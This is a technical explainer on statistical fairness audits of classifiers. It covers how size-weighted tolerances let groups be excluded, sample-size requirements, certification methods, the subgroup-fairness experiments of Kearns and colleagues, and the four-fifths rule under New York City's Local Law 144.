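With an acceptance rate of b = 0.1 and a tolerance of γ = 0.01, a classifier can reject everyone in a group that makes up a tenth of the population and still pass the audit. Suppose it accepts 100 out of 1,000 people. Parity would give a group of 100 people ten acceptances, but they get none. The shortfall of ten is 1% of the population, which is just within the tolerance.

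| Base rate b | Largest possible unfairness, b(1 − b) | Largest group that can be excluded, γ = 0.01 | Same, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99% | 99% |

An excluded group can't be larger than 1 − b, the share of people the classifier rejects. Where the table shows 95% or more, the excluded group is everyone the classifier rejected.

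A partly excluded group can be larger than a fully excluded one without the audit failing. If the group's acceptance rate is r, below the overall rate b, it can make up as much as γ/(b − r) of the population. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a fifth of the population can have half the overall acceptance rate.

When acceptance is rare, a favored group must be much smaller than a disfavored one for the classifier to pass. If the classifier accepts everyone in a group, the deviation is 1 − b, so the group can't be larger than γ/(1 − b), which is 1.1% of the population in the same example. The audit would pass a classifier that rejects everyone in a tenth of the population, but not one that accepts everyone in a fiftieth.

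An auditor can also choose the tolerance to rule out the exclusion of any group larger than a share s. The tolerance must then be at most sb, where b is the base rate. For groups of 2% and a base rate of 0.1, that is 0.002.

The limit applies to each group separately, so several excluded groups can pass together. Suppose 1,000 people fall into ten age bands of 100. The classifier accepts 20 people in each of the five younger bands and nobody in the five older ones. The base rate is again 0.1, and every band has an unfairness of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An audit of the ten bands passes at a tolerance of 0.01, although half the population has no chance of acceptance. The five older bands together have an unfairness of 0.05, so an auditor who also checks groups of the form "older than x" would detect the exclusion.

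### Base rates at which every classifier passes

The largest possible unfairness follows from a simple count. The share of people who are both in the group and accepted can't exceed a or b, whichever is smaller. The signed unfairness c is that share minus ab, so

c ≤ min(a, b) − ab.

The right side is a(1 − b) when a is at most b and b(1 − a) when a is at least b, so it never exceeds b(1 − b). The same bound holds for a disfavored group, because its unfairness equals that of its complement, which is favored.

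At b = 0.01 the ceiling is 0.0099, so every classifier passes an audit with a tolerance of 0.01. Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants, half of them women, and hires 100 people, all of them men. The unfairness toward women is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, half the tolerance.

Because b(1 − b) never exceeds b or 1 − b, a classifier cannot fail if either its base rate or its rejection rate is no higher than the tolerance. A bank that blocks 1% of payments would pass at a tolerance of γ = 0.01 even if every blocked payment came from customers of one ethnic group.

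### Separate limits on size and deviation

The definition that Kearns and colleagues used in 2017 has two limits, the smallest group size that the auditor must consider (α) and the largest deviation that such a group may have (β).

If β is below b, the classifier can exclude only groups smaller than α. With α = β = 0.05 and b = 0.1, any group that makes up at least 5% of the population must have an acceptance rate of at least 5%. The single tolerance of 0.01 allowed the classifier to exclude a group that made up 10% of the population.

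If β is at least b, an excluded group passes its own test whatever its size, because its deviation is b. The classifier can then fail only because of the people outside the group. Their acceptance rate is b/(1 − a), which exceeds b by ab/(1 − a). This excess is at most β if a is at most β/(b + β), which is half the population when β equals b. For example, an employer who hires 10% of applicants could hire a fifth of the men and none of the women, and pass with β = 0.1. This limit on a doesn't apply if the class doesn't contain the group's complement or if the complement is smaller than α.

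With two limits, protection therefore still depends on the base rate, but it is lost abruptly, rather than gradually, when b falls to β.

If an auditor sets γ = αβ, the single limit also provides the guarantee of the two limits, because a group of size α or more with an unfairness of at most αβ can't have a deviation above β. With α = β = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.0025, and the largest group that can be excluded at b = 0.1 is 2.5% of the population. The single limit is much stricter for large groups. A group containing half the population could deviate by 0.05 under the two limits, but only by 0.005 under the single one.

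### Dividing by the largest possible unfairness

Another remedy is to divide u by its ceiling, b(1 − b), so the scale runs from 0 to 1 at every base rate. The result is twice the distance between the group's balanced accuracy and one half. It also equals the difference between the group's share of accepted people and its share of rejected people.

The employer who hired 100 applicants hired only men, while men made up 4,900 of the 9,900 rejected applicants, or 49.5%. The rescaled unfairness is therefore 0.505, whereas u was 0.005.

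For a wholly excluded group, the rescaled unfairness is a/(1 − b). When b is one half, a rescaled tolerance of 0.04 is equivalent to γ = 0.01 and allows the exclusion of 2% of the population. As the base rate b falls toward zero, this allowance rises only to 4%, whereas with γ fixed at 0.01 it would grow to include everyone the classifier rejects.

But rescaling magnifies sampling noise along with real differences. At b = 0.01, an auditor needs about 25 times as many people as at b = 0.5 to measure the rescaled value with the same precision. Rescaling also gives too much weight to tiny favored groups. If an employer hires 100 of 10,000 applicants, including all five members of some group, those five hires produce a rescaled unfairness of 0.05, and the employer fails the audit.

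It also doesn't help small minorities, because the audit still weights groups by size. A classifier can exclude a group that makes up 1% of the population and still pass at a tolerance of 0.04.

### How many members it takes to show an exclusion

In practice, auditors have only a sample, and a small group may have no acceptances by chance. If the base rate b is known and the classifier treats everyone alike, it rejects all m members of a group with probability (1 − b)^m. For this probability to be 5% or less, the group needs at least 5 members when b is 0.5, 29 when b is 0.1 and 299 when b is 0.01.

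In each case, parity would have given the group about three acceptances (2.5, 2.9 and 2.99). The number of acceptances expected under parity therefore matters, rather than the number of members. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, with a base rate of 0.01, a random sample needs about 30,000 people to contain 299 members.

The 5% level is valid for one group chosen in advance. An auditor who tests 1,000 groups at that level can expect up to 50 false alarms from a classifier that treats everyone alike. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of groups. The last column below uses the 262,144 groups defined by 18 yes-or-no attributes.

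| Base rate b | Members needed, one group | 1,000 groups | 262,144 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 15 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 94 | 147 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 986 | 1,540 |

Searching a quarter of a million groups instead of testing one multiplies the required group size by only about five, whereas a low base rate increases the amount of data needed by far more.

At b = 0.1, Ferrara and colleagues give a minimum of 35 members, rather than 29, because of the test they use. For groups with few members, they first assume that all acceptance rates are equally likely, then update that assumption with the observed decisions. After m rejections and no acceptances, the probability that the group's true rate is above b is (1 − b)^(m + 1), if the rate for everyone else is known. Because the test checks for advantage as well as disadvantage, this probability must be below 2.5% to find disadvantage. At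 b = 0.1, this first happens at m = 35. By the same formula, the minimum at b = 0.01 would be 367.

The test also applies when some members of a group are accepted. In a group of ten, six rejections are enough to show a disparity if the classifier rejects 30% of the whole population, but eight are needed if it rejects 40%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses the term "no-power zone" for samples too small to show a disparity.

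### Whether sampling noise justifies the tolerance

Weighting unfairness by group size makes it possible to audit every group with one sample. Kearns and colleagues prove that the sample size needed to measure every group's unfairness to within ε grows roughly as 1/ε².

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that if the base rate is known, a sample of about 81,000 people is enough to measure the unfairness of all 262,144 groups to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Measuring every group's acceptance rate to within 0.01 by the same bound would take about 81,000 members of each group. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, this would require a sample of about 8.1 million people.

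This saving is smaller than it looks, because the weighted measure gains precision by giving a small group's treatment less weight, without providing more information about it. For a group that is 1% of the population, an error of 0.01 in u corresponds to an error of 100 percentage points in the acceptance rate.

Noise also can't explain why the exclusion bound is so loose. In a sample of n people, a group of size γ/b has nγ/b members. At the base rate b, they would be expected to have nγ acceptances, which doesn't depend on b. With γ = 0.01 and 300 people, the largest group that the audit allows to be excluded would be expected to have three acceptances, about the number needed for its exclusion to be statistically significant. After correcting for a search through 262,144 groups, significance requires about 1,550 people. In any larger sample, the audit passes some exclusions that are statistically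 significant even after this correction.

A fixed tolerance and a significance test can therefore disagree in both directions. Take a sample of 10,000 people, half of whom the classifier accepts, and two groups that each have an unfairness of 0.003:

- The first group has 100 members, of whom the classifier accepts 20. Chance alone would almost never produce so few.
- The second group has 5,000 members, of whom the classifier accepts 2,470, compared with 2,530 of the other 5,000. Chance could easily produce this difference.

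Ferrara and colleagues found the same pattern in predictions about incomes and criminal defendants. They trained classifiers on 20 random splits of each data set, tested every combination of race, age and sex, and compared the results with a size-weighted measure of the gap. No single cutoff on that measure separated the groups with significant disparities from the rest.

However, a significance test does not replace a tolerance. In a sample of a million people, a gap of 0.3 percentage points between two halves of the population would be significant, though few people would call it serious. An auditor needs to know both how large a disparity is and how strong the evidence for it is.

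### Certifying a group and flagging it

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for both tolerance and sample size. The auditor chooses a limit, such as 5 percentage points, then flags a group only with evidence that its disparity is above the limit and certifies it only with evidence that the disparity is below. If there isn't enough evidence for either, the group gets no verdict.

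The certificates have to hold for all groups at once. To find out how far chance could mislead the auditor, the method uses the bootstrap. It draws hundreds of new samples from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates every group's disparity in each one. For each new sample it records the largest size-weighted error in any group. The 90th percentile of these errors, t, becomes the safety margin. If the auditor wants to certify that a group's acceptance rate is at most 5 points below the overall rate, the observed deviation must be at least

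−0.05 + t/a.

Suppose t is 0.004. A group that is 40% of the population has a margin of 1 point, so the auditor can certify it if its observed rate is no more than 4 points below the overall rate. A group that is 8% of the population has a margin of 5 points, so its observed rate must be at least equal to the overall rate. For a group that is 4% of the population, the observed rate must be at least 5 points above the overall rate.

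Group size has opposite effects under this rule and under a fixed tolerance on the unfairness measure u. A small group passes the fixed tolerance unless its treatment is extreme, but this rule leaves it uncertified unless its observed treatment is unusually good. By refusing to certify, the auditor discloses uncertainty to the public that a pass would hide.

Cherian and Candès also give a version that reports a confidence bound for each group. For groups above a chosen size, the bound's margin shrinks with the square root of the number of members, as in an opinion poll, but the bounds for the largest groups become somewhat looser.

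They tested the certificates on simulated data. The groups were defined by intervals of an input variable, and the limit applied to prediction error instead of acceptance rates. The table shows the share of truly acceptable groups that the method certified across 200 trials at each sample size.

| Sample size | Certified, limit 0.5 | Certified, limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| 400 | 41.1% | 21.0% |
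| 1,600 | 70.9% | 57.0% |

Even with 1,600 examples, the method left three in ten acceptable groups uncertified at the looser limit. The guarantee against false certificates is only approximate in small samples. In a simulation where every group was almost exactly at the limit, the method issued at least one false certificate in 14.5% of trials with 100 examples, 17% with 400, and 9.5% with 1,600, compared with a target of 10%.

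Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee for flagging because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate. On average, at most 10% of the flagged groups should be false alarms. In tests on Californian census data, with 89 groups defined by age, race and gender and samples of 100 to 3,200 people, the average was never above 4.5%.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses "certify" differently. Its method tests whether the disparity is zero and issues a certificate of fairness whenever the test fails to reject that hypothesis. The method avoids the bootstrap and runs much faster, but a certificate is easier to get with less data.

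Suppose a classifier accepts half the population and 30% of a group. For a single group and a known base rate, the test statistic is about 1.6 if the group has ten members, 3.3 if it has 20 and 4.9 if it has 30. The 5% cutoff is 3.84, so the classifier gets its certificate with three acceptances out of ten or six out of 20, but not with nine out of 30, even though the acceptance rate is the same. A company that wanted this certificate would therefore have a reason to submit as little data as possible, whereas the rule of Cherian and Candès would require it to submit more.

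### Choosing whose decisions to see

So far the auditor has had a random sample of the population, which contains few members of small groups. An auditor who can submit cases to the classifier can choose them by group instead. To show that the classifier excludes a 1% minority when the base rate is 0.1, the auditor would need a random sample of about 2,900 people, but only 29 people if all of them belong to that minority. This largely removes the statistical reason for giving small groups less weight, at least for groups the auditor has named in advance.

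Two papers from 2026 work out how many decisions an auditor needs to see. Both measure the gap between groups' acceptance rates without weighting by group size.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study a company that plans to replace its model after the audit. The auditor sees a random sample of the current model's decisions and knows what kind of model will replace it. The auditor must estimate the gap between two groups and find a replacement with the same gap.

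If there are N possible replacements, the bound on the sample size is proportional to (18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ), where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the constant of proportionality is 1, then 1,000 possible replacements, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure give about 86,000 decisions. If the class of replacements is infinite, the bound contains the factor 1/(a(1 − a)), where a is one group's share of the sample. This factor is 4 for two equal groups and 101 when one group is 1% of the sample, so the audit needs about 25 times as many decisions in the second case.

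These are worst-case figures, and the experiments used far fewer decisions. Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on data about criminal defendants and 0.008 on data about students. They describe the errors as consistently below a tolerance of 0.005, but their results table shows larger errors. An error of 0.023 is about what ordinary sampling would produce, since the standard error of the gap is 0.032 with 500 people in each group and acceptance rates near one half.

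In their second paper, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) let the auditor choose the cases. Each query contains one person from each group, and the company reveals only the differences between its decisions about them. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the model accepts only the first person, −1 if it accepts only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average answer estimates the gap. Withholding the individual decisions makes the model harder to copy.

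The number of queries depends on what the auditor knows about the model. Estimating the gap directly takes on the order of (k/ε²) × ln(1/δ) queries for k groups. For two groups, an error ε of 0.01 and a failure probability δ of 5%, this is about 60,000, ignoring constants. If the auditor knows a class of models that includes the company's, a method that picks informative queries needs at most on the order of (D + ln(4/δ))/ε, where D measures the complexity of the class. With D = 10, that is about 1,400. The paper also proves that if the class is rich enough, no method can always succeed with fewer than roughly 1/(2ε) queries, or 50 here.

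The reduction in sample size comes from dividing by ε instead of ε², and it depends on choosing the right class. For a very complex model, D may be so large that direct estimation needs fewer samples. The company might also lie. Ajarra and Basu give a version of their method that tolerates false answers, provided each answer is more likely true than false.

Hiding the individual decisions also hides part of the base rate. Suppose the model accepts 10% of one group and nobody in the other. If the auditor randomly pairs people from the two groups, a tenth of the answers are +1 and the rest are 0. A model that accepts everyone in the first group and 90% of the second produces the same answers. Both models have a gap of 10 percentage points, but only the first rejects everyone in one group, and the auditor can't tell which model the company is using.

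## Experiments on data sets

Kearns and colleagues tested their method on Communities and Crime, a public data set that describes 1,994 US communities by 122 features. The classifier predicts which communities have high rates of violent crime. The 30% with the highest rates have the positive label, so always guessing "low crime" is wrong 30% of the time. The auditor has access to 18 protected attributes, such as the shares of different racial groups among the residents and the police.

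The experiment measures false positive rates, not acceptance rates. A false positive is a low-crime community that the classifier labels as high-crime. Unfairness is the share of all communities that are both low-crime and in the group, multiplied by the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* notes that this equals the parity measure u, calculated among low-crime communities only, multiplied by their share of the data, which is 0.7 here.

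### How the learner and the auditor take turns

The training method is a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor. In each round:

1. The learner picks a classifier that makes few errors, with a penalty for unfairness toward the groups found so far.
2. The auditor averages the decisions of all the classifiers picked so far and searches for the group with the greatest unfairness. If that unfairness exceeds the tolerance γ, the group adds to the learner's penalties.

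The result is the whole collection of classifiers, one of which is drawn at random for each decision. In theory, the game converges to the most accurate mixture that stays within the tolerance, but only in the limit and only if both programs always find their best move.

No fast program can guarantee finding the worst group, so both use linear regression. The auditor assigns each low-crime community a cost for being in the group, as in the cost-sensitive search described earlier. It then fits a weighted sum of the 18 attributes to these costs and forms a group from the communities with a negative predicted cost. This is quick, but the formula that fits the costs best on average may not find the worst group.

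Regression can fail badly, as the race-and-gender example shows. When a classifier accepts only black men and white women, neither race nor sex alone predicts its decisions. The best-fitting formula therefore gives both attributes a weight of zero and predicts the same cost for everyone. Regression finds no unfair group, although "black women" is a halfspace with an unfairness of 0.125.

### The trade-off on Communities and Crime

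Kearns and colleagues ran the game with many tolerances, and most runs had roughly settled by 8,000 rounds. The best classifiers ranged from an error of about 0.21 with no detected unfairness to an error of about 0.12 with an unfairness of 0.025. An unfairness of 0.025 means that the worst group found had about 50 more or fewer communities falsely labeled positive than the overall rate would give.

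The ceiling on this measure is 0.7 × f(1 − f), where f is the overall false positive rate. Kearns and colleagues don't give f for these classifiers, but the classifiers' error limits it. False positives make up 0.7f of all cases, and each one is an error, so when the error is 0.12, f is at most about 0.17. The ceiling is then at most 0.10, and an unfairness of 0.025 is at least a quarter of it.

The most accurate classifiers on these data sets have false positive rates far from the one half that the theorem assumes, but the auditor's cost-sensitive search doesn't depend on that condition.

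A result of zero on this measure is little evidence of statistical parity. A perfect classifier has no false positives, so its measured unfairness is zero for every group. It would still label groups of communities as high-crime at different rates if their crime rates differed.

### Equalizing single attributes first

In the 2017 version of the paper, Kearns and colleagues also tested whether fairness on single attributes is enough. They used a method by Agarwal and colleagues to train a classifier with roughly equal false positive rates across 36 groups, two for each protected attribute, and then audited it on halfspaces. The auditor found a group for which the classifier substantially violated the fairness constraint, although it roughly satisfied the constraint on each attribute alone.

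Fairness gerrymandering like that in the race-and-gender example can therefore arise with real data, but one classifier on one data set can't show how common it is.

### Four data sets

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) broadened the evidence by repeating the comparison on four data sets.

| Data set | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Error of always guessing the commoner label |
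|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | 0.30 |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | 0.49 |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | 0.47 |

On each data set, they trained some classifiers to be fair to halfspaces and others to be fair only on single attributes. They then audited both kinds on halfspaces, again for false positives.

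On Communities and Crime, training on halfspaces reduced unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. Training on single attributes reduced unfairness much less. The results on Adult were similar, but on Law School the two methods did about equally well. Adult has even fewer protected attributes than Law School, so a small number of them doesn't explain the Law School result.

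On the Student data set, training on halfspaces eliminated the detected unfairness, while training on single attributes left at least 0.002. With 396 students, 0.002 corresponds to less than one false positive, so this difference is negligible.

Some of the gaps may come from the cutoff used for a single attribute rather than from combinations of attributes. Kearns and colleagues defined single-attribute groups by splitting each continuous attribute at its mean, but the halfspaces also include groups with other cutoffs. For example, a classifier could treat communities above and below the average share of Black residents equally but treat those with a share above 60% differently.

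To illustrate an unfairness of 0.026, they describe a group with 10% of the population and a false positive rate that differs from the overall rate by 26 percentage points. The overall rate is at most 17% at an error of 0.12, so if the group's rate is higher, it is at most 43%. The classifier would then still label most of the group's low-crime communities correctly. Among low-crime communities, predicting the classifier's labels from group membership would therefore be less accurate than always guessing "low crime". An auditor who looked only for rules more accurate than that guess would miss this group.

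### Balanced data

Law School and Adult were originally much larger, with very uneven labels. In the full Adult data, only about a quarter of people have high incomes. Kearns and colleagues discarded records at random until the labels were about evenly split, because errors are hard to compare when one label is rare.

If the classifier stays the same, balancing also lowers every group's measured unfairness by a third, because people with low incomes make up half of the data instead of three quarters. Discarding data at random leaves each group's false positive rate unchanged on average.

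Balancing also affects how often a newly trained classifier accepts people. Its acceptance rate can't differ from the outcome rate by more than its error rate, so an accurate classifier trained on balanced data accepts about half of all people. The results on Law School and Adult are therefore weak evidence about a lender or employer that accepts one applicant in ten.

### What the auditor may have missed

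A group that the regression finds is proof of unfairness, but the regression can miss worse groups, so the unfairness it detects is a lower bound on the maximum.

Kearns and colleagues saw signs of such failures. A few classifiers trained on single attributes had a slightly better combination of error and subgroup unfairness than the best ones trained on halfspaces, which would be impossible if every search were perfect. On Adult, the game still hadn't settled after about 180,000 rounds.

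They therefore checked the auditor on Communities and Crime with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents. They varied the weight of each attribute from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and calculated the unfairness toward each of the 400 resulting groups. (Many of these are the same group, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes nothing.)

For the first classifier, the greatest unfairness was 0.028, and 61% of the 400 values were above 0.02. Communities with many white and relatively few Black residents had higher false positive rates. This pattern had reversed by round 7 and reversed again by round 13. After about 1,300 rounds, the greatest unfairness was below 0.0028, which corresponds to fewer than six communities.

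The regression had therefore guided the training well for these two attributes. This check can't be repeated for the full audit, because the same grid for 18 attributes would contain 20^18, or about 3 × 10^23, combinations of weights. Before any fairness training, the 18-attribute audit found an unfairness of 0.026, slightly less than the 0.028 that the grid found with two of the attributes. If both figures describe the same classifier, the regression failed to find a worse group in the full audit.

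### Exact searches

Newer methods replace regression with a search that can provably find the worst group. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) uses mixed-integer optimization, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables record which attribute values a group's definition requires. The software rules out many combinations at a time until no remaining group can be worse than the worst one found.

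*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses the difference between a group's share of accepted people and its share of rejected people, which is the rescaled unfairness u/(b(1 − b)) described earlier. The paper proves that, for any given classifier, this measure identifies the same worst group as u.

Němeček and colleagues find the group by treating the search as a classification problem. Their program predicts who was accepted, and it maximizes balanced accuracy by minimizing the average of its error rates on accepted and rejected people. This works at any base rate between 0 and 1.

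*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* reports that its exact search finds the group with the greatest u better than earlier methods do. It also uses the search during training, in a procedure much like the game between learner and auditor. Each time the software proposes a classifier, the search finds the most unfair group. If that group's unfairness exceeds the tolerance, the software adds a limit for that group that all later classifiers must satisfy. Fewer than ten limits were often enough, although the number of possible groups is exponential.

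The Python toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) offers this kind of exact search. It can also check a single group, named by the auditor, against a chosen tolerance.

If an exact search runs to completion and finds nothing above the tolerance, every group in the class passes on that data set. The warning by Hsu and colleagues about rounding errors in optimization software still applies. These searches also cover a narrower class, conjunctions, than the halfspaces in the experiments by Kearns and colleagues. But conjunctions include "black women", so an exact search would find the group that regression misses in the race-and-gender example.

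### From the data set to the population

Kearns and colleagues trained and audited on the same records and treated each data set as the whole population. With 18 attributes, regression will find some pattern even in random decisions. If a classifier labeled 17% of the 1,396 low-crime communities as high-crime at random, a rough calculation suggests that the regression would typically still return a group with an unfairness of about 0.01.

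The unfairness of 0.025 found on Communities and Crime is more than twice what chance alone would produce in new data of the same size, so it is unlikely to be just noise. The unfairness of less than 0.005 after training is smaller than chance would produce. It shows that the classifier treats groups nearly equally in the data set's 1,994 communities, but the classifier may be less fair in others.

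An exact search has the same limitation. Němeček and colleagues prove that the sample needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of groups grows exponentially. But their bound depends on the size of the smaller of two samples, and in an audit of decisions those samples are the accepted and the rejected people.

With 18 yes-or-no attributes, the smaller sample must contain about 129,000 people for an auditor to be 95% confident that the true maximum difference is at most 0.05 above the measured one. The auditor therefore needs about 258,000 people in total if the classifier accepts half of them, and about 1.3 million if it accepts a tenth. These are worst-case figures, so smaller samples may be enough in practice.

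With only a few attributes, the auditor can count every group, and sample size becomes the main difficulty. Ferrara and colleagues audited classifiers by race, age and sex, which gives at most 83 groups in COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, and 89 in Adult. They compared their significance tests with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the gap between a group's acceptance rate and everyone else's.

For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the 20 random splits of the data, so whether the group failed depended on which records the auditor used. The significance test found insufficient evidence in every split. For one large group in Adult, the gap stayed within the limit but was statistically significant.

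## Audits of hiring tools and the four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring tools usually compare the ratio of groups' acceptance rates, which employment law calls selection rates, instead of the difference between them. Under the four-fifths rule, the auditor divides each group's acceptance rate by the highest rate of any group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of an employer who accepts 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 0.74.

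Four US federal agencies set out the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a hiring test had an "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group, the agencies expected the employer to show that the test was valid, which could take a costly study. They generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four fifths of the highest group's rate. But they called this a "rule of thumb" for setting enforcement priorities. A smaller disparity could still count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if there were few applicants.

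### Ratios and differences

For two groups of equal size, the unfairness u is a quarter of the difference between their acceptance rates. The table compares the four-fifths rule with an audit with a tolerance of γ = 0.01. The second and fourth rows use rates from Raghavan and Kim.

| Acceptance rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Unfairness u | Tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 0.50 | Fails | 0.0025 | Passes |
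| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | Fails | 0.00125 | Passes |
| 20% and 16% | 0.80 | Just passes | 0.01 | Just passes |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | Passes | 0.0425 | Fails |
| 98% and 80% | 0.82 | Passes | 0.045 | Fails |

If the higher selection rate is h, the four-fifths rule allows a difference of up to 0.2h, which is an unfairness of 0.05h. This equals the tolerance when h is 20%. The rule is stricter than the tolerance when h is below 20% and looser when h is above it.

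In the last row, the employer rejects 2% of one group and 20% of the other, so members of the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected. The four-fifths rule does not detect this disparity because it compares only acceptance rates. However, a screen is equally unfair whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. The gap in acceptance rates also grows if an employer uses several such screens in a row. If two screens each accept 98% of one group and 80% of the other, the ratio of acceptance rates for the whole process is 0.67.

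The ratio doesn't depend on group size, so it protects small minorities better than a fixed tolerance. A group that makes up 5% of the population fails a tolerance of 0.01 only if its acceptance rate differs from everyone else's by more than 21 percentage points. Any difference that large also gives a ratio below 0.8. If a classifier rejects everyone in a group, the ratio is zero at any base rate.

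### Predicting the group from the decision

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) connected the four-fifths rule to prediction in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They predicted people's group from information about them, instead of predicting decisions from group membership as has been done so far.

Suppose an employer accepts a share h of men and a smaller share β of women. An auditor who sees only the decisions guesses that everyone accepted is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. The guess is wrong for a share β of women and a share 1 − h of men. The balanced error is the average of the two:

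balanced error = (β + 1 − h)/2 = 1/2 − (h − β)/2.

If the employer violates the four-fifths rule, β is at most 0.8h, so h is at least 1.25β. The difference h − β is then at least β/4, which gives

balanced error ≤ 1/2 − β/8.

A violation guarantees a balanced error of at most 0.45 when the employer accepts 40% of women, but only at most 0.49875 when it accepts 1%. An error of 0.49875 means about one more correct guess per 800 people than a coin flip would give.

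Balanced accuracy here averages over the two groups, whereas in the earlier sections it averaged over accepted and rejected people. It equals 1/2 + u/(2a(1 − a)), where u is the unfairness and a is either group's share of the population, so converting unfairness to balanced accuracy does not require the base rate. The base rate matters here only because the four-fifths rule uses a ratio of acceptance rates, and a given ratio corresponds to a smaller difference when acceptance is rare.

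Feldman and colleagues use the result to certify data without seeing the employer's algorithm, which may be secret. The auditor tries to predict applicants' sex from the other information in their applications. If a classifier uses only this information, accepts a share β of women and violates the four-fifths rule, its decisions predict sex with a balanced error of at most 1/2 − β/8. So if no predictor has an error that low, no classifier that uses only this information and accepts at least a share β of women can violate the rule.

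Conversely, if a predictor has a balanced error that low, where β is the share of women it labels as men, an employer who accepted everyone it labels as a man would violate the rule. Failing the test therefore shows that a discriminatory classifier is possible, not that the employer uses one. The reliability of a pass depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched for predictors, and Feldman and colleagues point out that better learning algorithms make the test more sensitive.

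At very low acceptance rates, the test can certify almost nothing. A classifier that accepts one man in a thousand and no women has a ratio of zero but a balanced error of 0.4995. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) considers the limiting case of a classifier that rejects everyone, which has a balanced error of exactly 1/2. The paper counts this as disparate impact, although the ratio is undefined (0/0).

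Feldman and colleagues suggest that a company could hide discrimination by interviewing many people from a protected group without hiring them, because this lowers β, the group's hiring rate. A lower β does weaken the guarantee, but it also makes the disparity in the actual decisions easier to see. If a company hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, then interviews another 900 women and hires none of them, the women's hiring rate falls from 60% of the men's rate to 6%.

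| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women's acceptance rate β | 30% | 3% |
| Four-fifths ratio | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Guaranteed balanced error, 1/2 − β/8 | 0.463 | 0.496 |
| Actual balanced error | 0.400 | 0.265 |

The tactic would therefore fail against an auditor who looks at the decisions themselves. The signal is weak only if the company accepts few people from either group.

### What New York City requires

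New York City's Local Law 144 makes ratios of this kind public. According to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates the acceptance rate for each sex and for each race or ethnicity category in the EEO-1 report, a form that large employers file with the federal government. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the "impact ratio". As Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains, the auditor must repeat the calculation for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women or white men, but may leave out the impact ratio of any category with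 less than 2% of the people in the data.

The public summary must also explain the source of the data and give the number of candidates and the number of people whose category is unknown. The summary must stay on the employer's website for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*).

The following figures are invented to show how such an audit works. A tool screens 1,000 applicants and accepts 200.

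| Group | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Impact ratio | Unfairness u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 390 | 78 | 20% | 0.71 | 0 |
| White women | 395 | 79 | 20% | 0.71 | 0 |
| Black men | 100 | 28 | 28% | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| Black women | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| Native American men and women | 15 | 0 | 0% | May be left out | 0.003 |

If the totals for each sex include the seven Native American men and eight Native American women, the tool accepts 21.3% of men and 18.7% of women, a ratio of 0.88. It accepts 20% of white applicants and 21.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.93. Only when race and sex are combined is it clear that the tool accepts Black women at about half the rate of Black men. An audit with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass every group in the table.

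White men and white women have impact ratios below 0.8 even though their acceptance rate equals the overall rate. This is because the ratio compares each group with the group that has the highest acceptance rate, which may be high partly by luck. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 20% chance of acceptance, and the data has ten groups of 100 people. The highest group rate will typically be about 26%, so a group at exactly 20% gets a ratio of about 0.76.

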